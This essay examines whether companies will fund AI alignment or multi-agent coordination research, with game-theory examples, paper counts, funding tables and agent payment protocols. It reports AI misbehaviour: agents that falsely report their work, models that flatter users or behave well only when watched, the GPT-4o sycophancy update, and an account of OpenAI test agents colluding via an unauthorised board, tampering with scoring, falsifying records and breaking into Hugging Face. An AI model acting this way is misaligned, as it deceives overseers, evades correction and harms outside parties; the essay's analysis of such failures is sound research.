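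It can be hard to tell which of the two games a real case is, and people's beliefs can turn one into the other. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) modelled AI researchers deciding whether to follow voluntary ethical rules. Following the rules takes a fraction *c* of a researcher's resources. If too few people in a group follow them, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of their resources with probability *r*. A researcher whose choice decides whether the group succeeds therefore gains by following the rules when *r* times *m* is greater than *c*. For instance, it is worth giving up 10% of one's resources to avoid a 60% chance of losing half.

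Simulated researchers tend to copy others who are doing better. For some combinations of risk, group size and the sacrifice cooperation requires, the only stable result is that nearly everyone ignores the rules, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Other combinations have a second stable result, in which many people follow the rules. Cooperation does best in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and people think failure would be dangerous. The model uses perceived risk, so research that convinced developers that uncoordinated agents were dangerous could make them more willing to adopt a remedy, even if the remedy had not improved.

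A grant can fix a shortage of research, but it can't make developers use a method that puts them at a disadvantage. Critch's argument holds if either the shortage or the disadvantage prevents coordination. More researchers could help if nobody has invented a good method, but if one exists and companies won't use it, the extra effort should probably go into rules or enforcement.

### When would a company pay?

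Industry concentration can help solve this problem, as the 40% threshold shows. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, finds that in the 1920s and 1930s American companies were more likely to invest in science if they were large and operated in concentrated industries, where they could keep more of the benefit. Firms in concentrated industries published 3.5 times as much research as firms in competitive ones, according to a summary of the same work in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this in AI, citing a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed.

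Arrow gave a reason to doubt that monopoly encourages research. If a monopolist earns 10 before a major invention and would earn 14 after it, the invention is worth only 4 to it. An outside inventor who could license the same invention to a competitive industry might collect the whole 14. His comparison leaves out the difficulty of charging for an idea, and he accepted that a monopoly may find this easier. Coordination research is especially hard to charge for, so concentration probably helps its funding more than it hurts, although it also gives a few companies more power over everyone else.

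A company could also limit the benefit to those who pay for it. Suppose the developer in the example can license the coordination method to its nine rivals for 2 each. It earns 18 from them and 3 from its own customers, well above the cost of 12, and each rival still gains 1. But exclusion is more harmful here than with most inventions, because if one developer refuses to pay, its agents won't use the method, and agents that do will still run into them.

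A company could also give the method away and charge for something that goes with it. Ships could use Britain's early lighthouses without paying, but they needed space in a port, so ports collected the dues that often paid for the lights. In AI, a marketplace might publish rules for fair bargaining between agents and take a fee on each sale. The coordination project is worth 40 and costs 12, so a marketplace whose fees captured 30% of the benefit would break even, whether or not it built any agents itself.

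An agent developer may be in a similar position if its own product sells better when other companies' agents are well behaved. Few people would pay for a personal agent that can't book a restaurant because other agents have taken every table. This gives the developer a reason to fund a remedy, but only a weak one unless the developer has many customers or its customers suffer more than most. The 4 that each developer's customers gain in the example already includes benefits of this kind.

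Companies also fund research for reasons that have little to do with its findings. Economists have suggested that funding research helps companies follow academic science, attract talented scientists and improve their reputation with investors, customers and regulators. These motives could easily extend to coordination research, though a company that mainly wants a good reputation might stop once it has done enough to be noticed.

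### Alignment research is partly a public good too

The contrast between the two projects is sharp partly because the alignment method stays secret. If the developer published it and every rival used it to give its own customers a benefit of 20, the method would be worth 200 in total. The developer would still earn 15, as long as its customers didn't leave for the improved rivals. That is 7.5% of the total, the same share it would earn from the coordination project (3 out of 40). It would pay for alignment because the benefit to its own customers is large compared with the cost, even though most of the total goes to others.

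If an equally useful alignment project cost 18, no developer would fund it alone, even though it would be worth more than ten times its cost. The original project would also stop making a profit if rivals used the published method to win customers and the developer lost just a fifth of its 15 in revenue. The developer could avoid this by keeping the method secret, but then nobody else's agents would become safer.

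*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory AI safety research is probably in short supply because it has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed, hard to trace or spread over many people.

Companies can also underfund safety that their own customers want. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give wrong legal advice about cancellations. Safety training by the AI company helps all the agencies. Together they may be willing to pay more for better training, but each negotiates its own fee, and the AI company receives only part of what the improvement is worth. It may therefore spend less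 on safety than would be best for the industry. The agencies tend to spend more on their own safety training than would maximise the industry's profits, because they are competing for the same customers. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where a company would have even more trouble charging the people it protects.

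## Do companies have enough reason to solve single-principal alignment?

Few people would keep paying for an assistant that ignored their instructions, so every AI developer has some reason to work on single-principal alignment. But Critch's argument that extra alignment researchers would be more useful elsewhere depends on the stronger claim that companies will, for their own reasons, keep AI systems under control as the systems become more capable.

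### How safety research became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots usable, came out of safety research. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, which was then a non-profit, showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which they preferred. The system learned to do more of what people chose. Developers now train language models in much the same way. The model writes answers to a prompt, people or other models rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

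Without alignment, a language model trained only to predict text may answer a polite question with abuse. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that releasing a product like ChatGPT to ordinary consumers would have been unthinkable until 2021, and that alignment has since largely solved the problem of toxic replies to users who didn't seek them. The essay *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

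Customers also complain when a product stops doing what they want. When Stability AI retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data without sexual images, many users were angry and some decided to train their own models, according to a reader of Christiano's *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (2022). The reader knew of one person who had bought a machine with four high-end AI chips because of the change.

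All this supports Critch, since companies adopted a safety method and kept paying for it once it helped them sell products. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success. When ChatGPT came out, the blog Astral Codex Ten described companies trying to stop chatbots from saying offensive things while journalists tricked the chatbots into saying them. The safety organisation Redwood Research had just trained a story-writing model to avoid violent scenes, but clever prompts could still produce them. The companies badly wanted to avoid embarrassment, so the difficulty of the problem explains their failures better than a lack of interest does.

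### What buyers cannot check

Ana can see whether her agent bought a heater and how much the heater cost, but she can't easily check whether the agent compared twenty shops, as it told her, or only three. An agent that looks at three shops and reports twenty is cheaper to run, and Ana will be just as pleased with it.

Christiano works on alignment mainly because he puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. He worried that people would equate alignment with the bland, inoffensive products companies were using it to make. Those products also had faults the companies did not want. He pointed out that ChatGPT often made up facts and defended them when a user objected. He expected honesty to become more important and harder to achieve once AI systems know enough to make claims that people can't verify.

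Some invented figures illustrate why. Suppose that users can check eight answers in ten, and approve of 90% of the accurate ones. Among the answers they can't check, they approve of 90% of flattering answers but only 70% of frank ones. A model that is always honest gets approval for 86% of its answers. A model that is honest when users can check and flatters them when they can't gets approval for 90%, so training on approval favours it. If the questions get harder and users can check only four answers in ten, the honest model's approval falls to 78%, while the other model's stays at 90%.

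A company can narrow the gap by paying experts to check answers that its customers can't. It has good reason to do so if customers will eventually discover the mistakes, because its reputation would suffer. Christiano also noted that companies' decisions about how their products behave get intense scrutiny, since anyone can run a model many times to see what it does. The market should therefore reward good everyday behaviour fairly well. It offers much less reward for honesty about things nobody can verify, or for good behaviour in rare situations or when a system has worked out that nobody is watching.

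Fixing a model's visible faults can make the others harder to notice. The blog Cold Takes describes how companies look for conditions in which a model gives false or toxic answers, penalise it for them and reward better ones. The faults become much rarer, "as far as anyone can tell", but they would look just as rare if the model had learned to behave well only when somebody was checking. Some people conclude from the improvement that companies are investing enough in safety after all.

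In the comments on his 2020 post, Critch agreed that he was more or less assuming that companies release a technology once it reaches a certain level of reliability. If they do, better robustness research mostly brings the release date forward without making the product much more reliable. Christiano thought that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better research would also make the released product more reliable. On either view, companies and their customers decide when a system is reliable enough, and they may settle for much less than safety requires.

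Critch calculated that if AI systems carry out an operation a million times, and a single failure could be disastrous, one needs to be about 99.99994% sure of each operation to be even 55% sure that none will fail. Most customers would probably be happy with an assistant that made a serious mistake in one task out of 10,000, which is about a hundred mistakes over a million tasks. That is tolerable if the mistakes are wrong restaurant bookings, but not if one of them could kill a great many people.

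One reader replied to Critch's post with a similar objection, that technology companies would have an incentive to release AI with "slipshod alignment". The reader would have agreed with Critch if alignment were so easy that any product that passed a company's internal review and didn't immediately lead to lawsuits was safe enough not to end the world. The reader doubted this, and concluded that aligning AI with one person and with many would both need special effort.

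An article in the magazine Reboot questions whether methods developed to make a useful product are suited to averting a catastrophe at all. This doubt seems too sweeping, because a model that doesn't follow ordinary instructions is unlikely to follow important ones. But it is a good reason not to treat sales as a measure of alignment.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

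OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but it did not require a sycophancy test before release. It went with the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

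OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

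The episode fits the invented figures well. Each user was the model's only principal, and the model served them badly by giving them what they rewarded. But OpenAI reversed the update within days because the flattery was so obvious. A milder version might have lasted much longer.

OpenAI also promised to treat deception and made-up facts as reasons to hold back a model, even one that users liked. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for these problems to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked a launch. Companies can evidently learn to look beyond their customers' immediate approval, although in this case it took a public failure.

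### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were running separately had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on their tasks, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

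The agents' most common reason for joining was to find out how the test was scored so they could trick or tamper with the scoring. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified results in the record. The examples the investigators saw were only trials and were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Still, a company relying on those records would have had a less accurate picture of what its agents were doing.

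Many agents took part, but they all had the same principal, OpenAI. It had a strong reason to want agents that did its tests honestly, since it can't tell how good a model is if the model cheats. This suggests that the problem arose at least partly because single-principal alignment is difficult. According to Axios, researchers think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

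There are also signs that OpenAI had spent too little on alignment. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. After the attack, OpenAI introduced stricter alignment requirements and put significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it now also monitors more closely which tools agents use and how they use them. These measures have a commercial cost, since OpenAI could have used the computing power to train or sell models, but it could probably have afforded at least some of them in May. Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, whose losses would not automatically appear in OpenAI's accounts.

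The investigation can't settle how much each cause contributed. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it didn't assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. METR has since called for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that outsiders would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They can currently do this only with the developer's permission.

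Greenblatt calls the main model in the attack a "highly-persistent internal model". Persistence is useful to customers, who want an agent to find another way when a web page doesn't load, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a rule. Customers will reward an agent for getting around technical problems, but they may never find out that it also got around a rule. The investigation doesn't show that commercial pressure made the model persistent, though.

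OpenAI's closer monitoring also depends partly on models writing out their reasoning. Customers want models that solve harder problems, and they have little reason to care whether a model wrote out each step. If models learned to solve these problems without writing out the steps, the product could improve while becoming harder to oversee, even if the company spent as much on alignment as before.

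Customers can see even less than outside investigators. A customer might pay extra for alignment that holds when nobody is watching, but if the customer can't tell which company has achieved it, a careful company can't easily charge more than a careless one.

### Why a careful company can lose

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues more broadly that companies might spend too little on the safety of their own systems. All three authors were at OpenAI when they wrote it. They use "responsible development" to mean keeping the risk of harm to users and society acceptably low, which includes security and wider social effects as well as alignment.

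They accept that markets usually encourage companies to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods, and companies fear lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. But customers can't inspect a complex AI model any more than they can inspect the software in an aircraft, and the company may be overconfident about it. Some harms are also externalities. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, pedestrians were at risk as well as drivers.

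Competition can create another problem even if customers know exactly how safe each product is. In this example, which uses invented figures, companies A and B are building similar AI systems. The first to release its system will earn 100 and the second 40. If both work at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. Careful alignment work adds 10 to a company's earnings from its system, but it takes time. If one company takes care and the other hurries, the careful one has only a 30% chance of being first. The table gives their expected earnings, with A's first.

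| | **B takes care** | **B hurries** |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 80, 80 | 68, 82 |
| **A hurries** | 82, 68 | 70, 70 |

Each company earns 2 more by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and earn 70 each, although they could have earned 80 each and sold better-aligned products. Each system in this example has one principal, who wants it to be aligned. The companies neglect alignment because they can't coordinate.

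Other industries also reward speed, so Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, for instance, don't end up in the same position. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure have made carelessness expensive. In the example, a penalty of more than 2 for hurrying would be enough to deter it.

The argument also depends on how much a company gains by being first. Taking care lowers a company's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and being first is worth 60 more than being second, so the expected loss is 12. If the second company earned 60 instead of 40, the expected loss would fall to 8, and both companies would take care. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that entering a market later is often better, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research. They described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios.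 Because other motives usually favour safety, they also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this.

Askell and colleagues also say that companies cooperate more easily when they trust each other, when they have a lot to gain if all take care and a lot to lose if nobody does, and when a company loses little by taking care alone and gains little by cheating. The example is quite hopeful by these standards, because mutual care is worth 10 to each company and cheating gains only 2. Real AI companies may face a much larger prize for being first, and they can't easily see how careful their rivals are.

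Critch himself described something similar in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. He imagined companies run by automated chief executives that regularly consult their boards. Consultation slows the companies down, so the boards tell the systems to act without asking, even though the decisions will then match the boards' wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop. Critch concluded that researchers should work on how such companies could negotiate an end to this practice, but he acknowledged that cheaper and faster alignment methods would make the boards less tempted by it.

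Alignment research can therefore help end a race. If a new method let a company take the same care while giving up only 15 percentage points of its chance of being first, the expected loss would be 9, less than the 10 that care is worth. Both companies would then take care without any agreement. An outside researcher could bring this about by publishing the method, while a company that discovered it might prefer to keep it secret to protect its lead.

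Critch's division between one principal and many is therefore a poor guide to what companies will fund. They have good reason to fund work whose results customers can recognise and reward, including some work that involves many principals, such as the shared formats that let agents trade. They have less reason to pay for alignment that nobody can check, or that would make them fall behind competitors, even when a system has only one principal. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) advises governments, international organisations and philanthropic foundations on how to support alignment work, which it describes as important for both commercial and safety reasons. These funders could do the most good by funding alignment research that companies can't turn into sales.

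## How much coordination research is done, and who pays for it?

If AI companies pay for alignment and neglect coordination, their publications should show it. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found that 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. None was mainly about multi-agent safety, which they defined as understanding and reducing risks from interactions between AI systems.

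### Eighty safety papers

Delaney and colleagues, much like Critch, wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They defined eleven research areas, assigned each paper to the one that fitted it best, and predicted how companies' interest in each area would change.

| Research area | What it studies | Papers | Forecast for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
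| Enhancing human feedback | Training on people's judgements, even of answers they struggle to assess | 31 | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | Stays high |
| Robustness | Keeping behaviour acceptable on unusual inputs | 10 | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | Stays high |
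| Power-seeking tendencies | Whether AI systems try to gain power, and how to stop them | 3 | Rises somewhat |
| Honest AI | Getting systems to report their beliefs accurately | 3 | Rises somewhat |
| Safety by design | New kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | Little change |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Rises somewhat |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Simple models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them | 1 | Little change |
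| Multi-agent safety | Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Little change |
| Controlling untrusted AI | Limiting the damage a misaligned system can do | 0 | Rises somewhat |

Companies keep some research private to stay ahead of rivals or to avoid helping attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked what a company would gain from work in each area. Safety research can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, and make its products more useful. Human feedback does all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content, and much more helpful. But even here, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor methods that already work over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

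Companies have less incentive to work on multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues repeated Critch's point that when several systems fail together, it may be unclear whom to blame, and added that this also makes such failures hard to regulate. A company therefore has less to fear from the public or from regulators. Companies might also need to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets. They have a stronger commercial reason to do the work, because agents that deal well with other agents will be valuable. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to matter more to companies as they released more agents, but thought the difficulty of assigning blame might remain.

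Delaney and colleagues named three areas that had few papers and that companies were unlikely to find much more attractive in future: multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design. Only multi-agent safety is about interactions between systems. Research on model organisms involves deliberately building models with faults such as deception, which may alarm the public, invite regulation and weaken a company's defence in court if a similar fault later does harm. Safety by design could take many years to produce results, and there is no well-researched alternative to the current way of building AI. Model organisms and safety by design would both help with single-principal alignment, so Critch's division doesn't predict which areas companies neglect. The incentives Delaney and colleagues describe predict this better, but researchers at Anthropic pioneered model organisms even though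 the company had little to gain commercially.

### What the zero leaves out

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the count makes multi-agent safety look more neglected than it was. They searched the companies' websites and looked for preprints with safety keywords in the title and a first author at one of the companies. These searches missed *Melting Pot 2.0*, a set of tests for behaviour such as cooperation in groups of AI systems, because its title contains none of the keywords. DeepMind also had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems that did not describe its work as safety research.

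Delaney and colleagues cite four works of this kind from the period. If the search had found them all, multi-agent safety would have had 4 papers out of 84, or about 5%, and ranked fifth among the eleven areas, ahead of honesty and power-seeking but still far behind human feedback.

The rule about first authors also hides joint work. Contributors to the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues on multi-agent risks included seven people at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at Meta. But Hammond was at the Cooperative AI Foundation and the University of Oxford, so under the rule the report would count as company research only if one of the companies put it on its website.

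Delaney and colleagues put each paper in a single area, which may also hide some multi-agent work. For example, they classed debate as human feedback, although it involves two AI systems.

An area may also have no company papers because it is new. Research on controlling untrusted AI had none either, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that used that label. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach by May 2025. Multi-agent safety was less new, since DeepMind had worked on related problems for years, but the products that make it urgent were new.

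### Later evidence

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger count, covering 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI covered areas where released products might do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The search did not include interactions between agents, so it can't update Delaney's count of zero. But it supports the broader idea that companies study the model more than they study what happens once people use it.

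Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own products. However, the universities did only slightly better, at 6%, and they don't sell chatbots, so something else must also be holding the work back. One likely cause is that outsiders can't easily get companies' records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of researchers worried about existential risk, who tend to see the model itself as the source of danger. If this is right, alignment research is popular partly because of what researchers believe, and coordination research could become popular in the same way without becoming profitable.

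Counting papers is also becoming less reliable as a measure of research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. DeepMind, which had done the most multi-agent work of any company, may have published less to keep its findings from competitors.

DeepMind has nevertheless published on the subject since Delaney's count. *Distributional AGI Safety*, one of the papers behind the joint funding call by the Cooperative AI Foundation, DeepMind and others, considers what would happen if very capable AI emerged from a network of less capable, specialised systems. *AI Agent Traps* examines how hostile environments can exploit an agent.

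These papers haven't changed how developers usually test AI. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and complained that developers test their systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They wanted tests of how well models cooperate and whether groups of them can collude or get around safeguards. Sixteen months later, Google DeepMind wrote that most safety evaluations still analyse models in isolation, and that nobody yet had the tools to predict or monitor how large groups of agents behave. DeepMind was announcing funding for the problem, so it had some interest in saying this, but it was also admitting to a gap in its own field.

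### What researchers would like to fund

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts which of 105 areas of technical safety research deserved more money. Respondents rated two statements from 1 to 5. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing the economy more than $10 billion. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

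Tests and measurements for multi-agent systems came seventh, with 18.35, and multi-agent security came eighth, with 18.29. The safety of multi-agent interactions, including unexpected abilities that emerge from them, came eleventh. Every multi-agent area reached the top 30. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay within the next two years for multi-agent testbeds, which are simulated environments where researchers can watch agents interact.

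This is weak evidence, because only 53 of the 515 invited researchers took part, and at most seven rated any of these three areas. If one of the seven had given multi-agent tests one point less for importance, that area would have fallen from seventh to tenth. Respondents chose which areas to rate and were asked to stick to their own expertise, so those who rated multi-agent research probably included people who do it. They may know it best, but they also have reasons to want more money for it.

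Evaluating deception came third in the survey and monitoring individual AI agents came fourth, both ahead of all the multi-agent areas. So the survey doesn't show that experts preferred coordination to alignment, either. The respondents evidently thought both kinds of work could use more money.

### Who pays

Governments and philanthropies now run several programmes on coordination. The largest is Scaling Trust, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the programme has a budget of nearly £50 million and aims to produce agents that can coordinate securely on people's behalf. The money goes to open-source tools, fundamental research, and an "Arena" where teams will compete for prizes by getting AI systems to coordinate under attack. Grants for tools and research range from £100,000 to £3 million, according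 to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026).

The Cooperative AI Foundation is much smaller but more specialised. It began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Its largest early awards included $500,000 over four years for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies the game theory of cooperation between AI systems. It also supports doctoral students, and 240 people applied for its 2026 fellowships, 35% more than the year before.

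The table sets these programmes beside some that mainly concern single systems.

| Programme | Sum | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Single systems: mathematical guarantees of safety |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Coordination between agents |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | £27 million | Single systems: alignment |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call for proposals | $40 million planned | Mostly single systems: 21 areas of technical safety |
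| Macroscopic Ventures, commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million | Coordination and cooperation |
| Open Philanthropy, grants in 2024 | About $12 million | Single systems: alignment and oversight |
| Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others, 2026 call | Up to $10 million | Coordination between agents |

Delaney and colleagues give the figure for Safeguarded AI, and O'Brien and colleagues give the one for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. The 2024 estimate comes from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of this work that year.

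The coordination programmes add up to a little over half as much as the others. Delaney counted no company papers on coordination, and comparing the two suggests that the shortage was greater in company papers than it is now in grants. The comparison is rough because some of the sums cover one year and others cover several, and the table may count some money twice, since ARIA is also a partner in the 2026 call. More importantly, the table leaves out what companies spend on aligning their own models, which they don't report separately. Critch's argument is about this spending, which is probably far larger than any of these grants, and no total for alignment is defensible without it.

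Much of the coordination money has yet to produce any research. ARIA planned to open its Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. The 2026 call closed in August, and its funders planned to choose projects in the autumn. Those projects will last one or two years and can receive up to $1 million each, so the fund could pay for as few as ten.

The rules of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call for proposals reflect Critch's argument. The foundation expects market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and miss others, and it judges proposals partly on whether a "clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes a commercial solution unlikely. For-profit companies can join a project but can't lead one. This criterion shows that the funders find the argument convincing, but it also means the winning projects will be a poor sample of coordination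 research, since the judges will have favoured work that companies don't want to do.

Google's support for the call seems less surprising given that OpenAI funds outside alignment research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Companies evidently give some money to both kinds of research when other funders share the cost.

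Demand for alignment money also far exceeded what the project could provide. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but 41 had been good enough to shortlist. Good researchers outside the companies therefore can't count on a grant for alignment research.

### Which research counts?

The estimates above depend on what counts as coordination research, and much multi-agent research has little to do with coordination between principals. Hammond and colleagues separate miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions, from conflict, in which agents with different goals end up worse off than they need to be. To illustrate miscoordination, they trained one model to drive by American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass,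 and another by Indian rules, under which drivers move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Researchers have studied coordination between agents with a shared goal for decades, and much of the work on cooperation in AI covers only this. Such agents usually work for one principal, like a team of agents that all shop for Ana. Hammond and colleagues expect failures to coordinate on a shared goal to become less common as models get better at communicating. Conflict between agents with different goals could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing their own side's interests. There could therefore be many multi-agent papers but too few on cases like Ana and Ben's.

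Hammond and colleagues also study collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when pricing algorithms keep petrol expensive. This should count as coordination research too, because drivers who pay more for petrol need protection just as Ben does.

Game theory and mechanism design make the boundary even harder to draw. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result, and the shop's limit of one heater each is a very simple case. Economists have worked on such problems for decades. If all of their work counts, coordination is a large and well-established academic subject, but there is very little coordination research on the most advanced AI agents. The Singapore Consensus noted that researchers have not yet applied the best cooperation methods to them. Counting only research on these agents is more relevant to Critch's argument, but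 it leaves out knowledge that a new researcher could easily use.

The same mathematics can also serve alignment. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invites research on incentives that steer strategic AI agents towards good outcomes, and refers applicants to Hammond and colleagues for a broader list of problems. A grant might pay for research on rules under which two AI systems expose each other's lies to the person they both work for. That would be alignment research, but similar rules might help agents that serve different principals trust each other. Some of the £27 million in the table therefore probably also supports coordination.

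Scaling Trust has the opposite problem, because its tools include not only negotiation but also ways to work out what an agent's user wants, which is part of single-principal alignment. Before the main programme, ARIA paid for short exploratory projects, one on formally verified coordination between agents and another on trust in molecular memory. If only a third of the nearly £50 million went to bargaining, commitment and similar problems, the coordination programmes in the table would total about a quarter as much as the others, instead of a little over half.

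Security is another borderline case. Ana would pay for an agent that other agents can't trick, so companies have a reason to fund research on the traps that DeepMind describes. She has less reason to pay for one that treats Ben fairly. A count of multi-agent safety papers could include both kinds of research, although Critch would expect companies to fund only the first.

ARIA also hopes that agents will greatly reduce the cost of finding trading partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements. Many businesses would pay for that, so some of the public money may go to work that companies would have funded themselves.

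## What coordination between different principals' agents do companies already pay for?

By late 2026, an AI agent made by one company could look up an agent made by another, give it a job and pay for the result using protocols, which are published rules that anyone can use for free. The protocols are meant to provide interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to exchange messages, identities and payments. Companies wrote most of these protocols and released them even though their rivals benefit too. This is the best evidence against the claim that markets neglect coordination.

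### How Ana's agent would buy a heater

Suppose that Ana's agent and the shop's agent come from different companies and that both follow the current protocols.

Ana's agent first has to find the shop's agent. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, an agent's owner publishes a file called an agent card at a fixed place on its website. The card lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). No standard directory of these cards exists, so Ana's agent must already know the shop's address or get it from a catalogue.

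A fake card could send Ana's agent to a fraudster, so the shop can sign its card cryptographically, which lets Ana's agent check that nobody has altered it. But Ghumare warns that a valid signature doesn't show whether the company behind it deserves trust, which Ana's agent has to work out separately.

Her agent then sends a message, and the shop's agent opens a task, such as quoting for one heater with delivery by Friday. Each task moves through standard stages, including "working", "input required" and "completed", so both sides can track its progress. Neither agent can see the other's model, memory or plans. The shop's agent can check the stock database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed to connect agents to tools and data.

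The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) adds standard ways to search a catalogue, fill a basket and check out. The shop publishes a list of the features it supports, and each request from Ana's agent points to a similar list. According to *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026), the shop's system then uses only the features on both lists.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers the payment. Ana signs a permission, called a mandate, to buy one heater for at most $90. She signs it on a screen that no language model controls, and her agent can then do the rest. The shop signs the basket and the price. Ana's agent signs a second mandate for that exact basket and sends the payment mandates to the company that holds her card details. That company checks them against her limits and issues a payment token. The shop checks the basket against Ana's mandate, its payment processor checks the token, and both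 return signed receipts. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes these records as evidence in a dispute.

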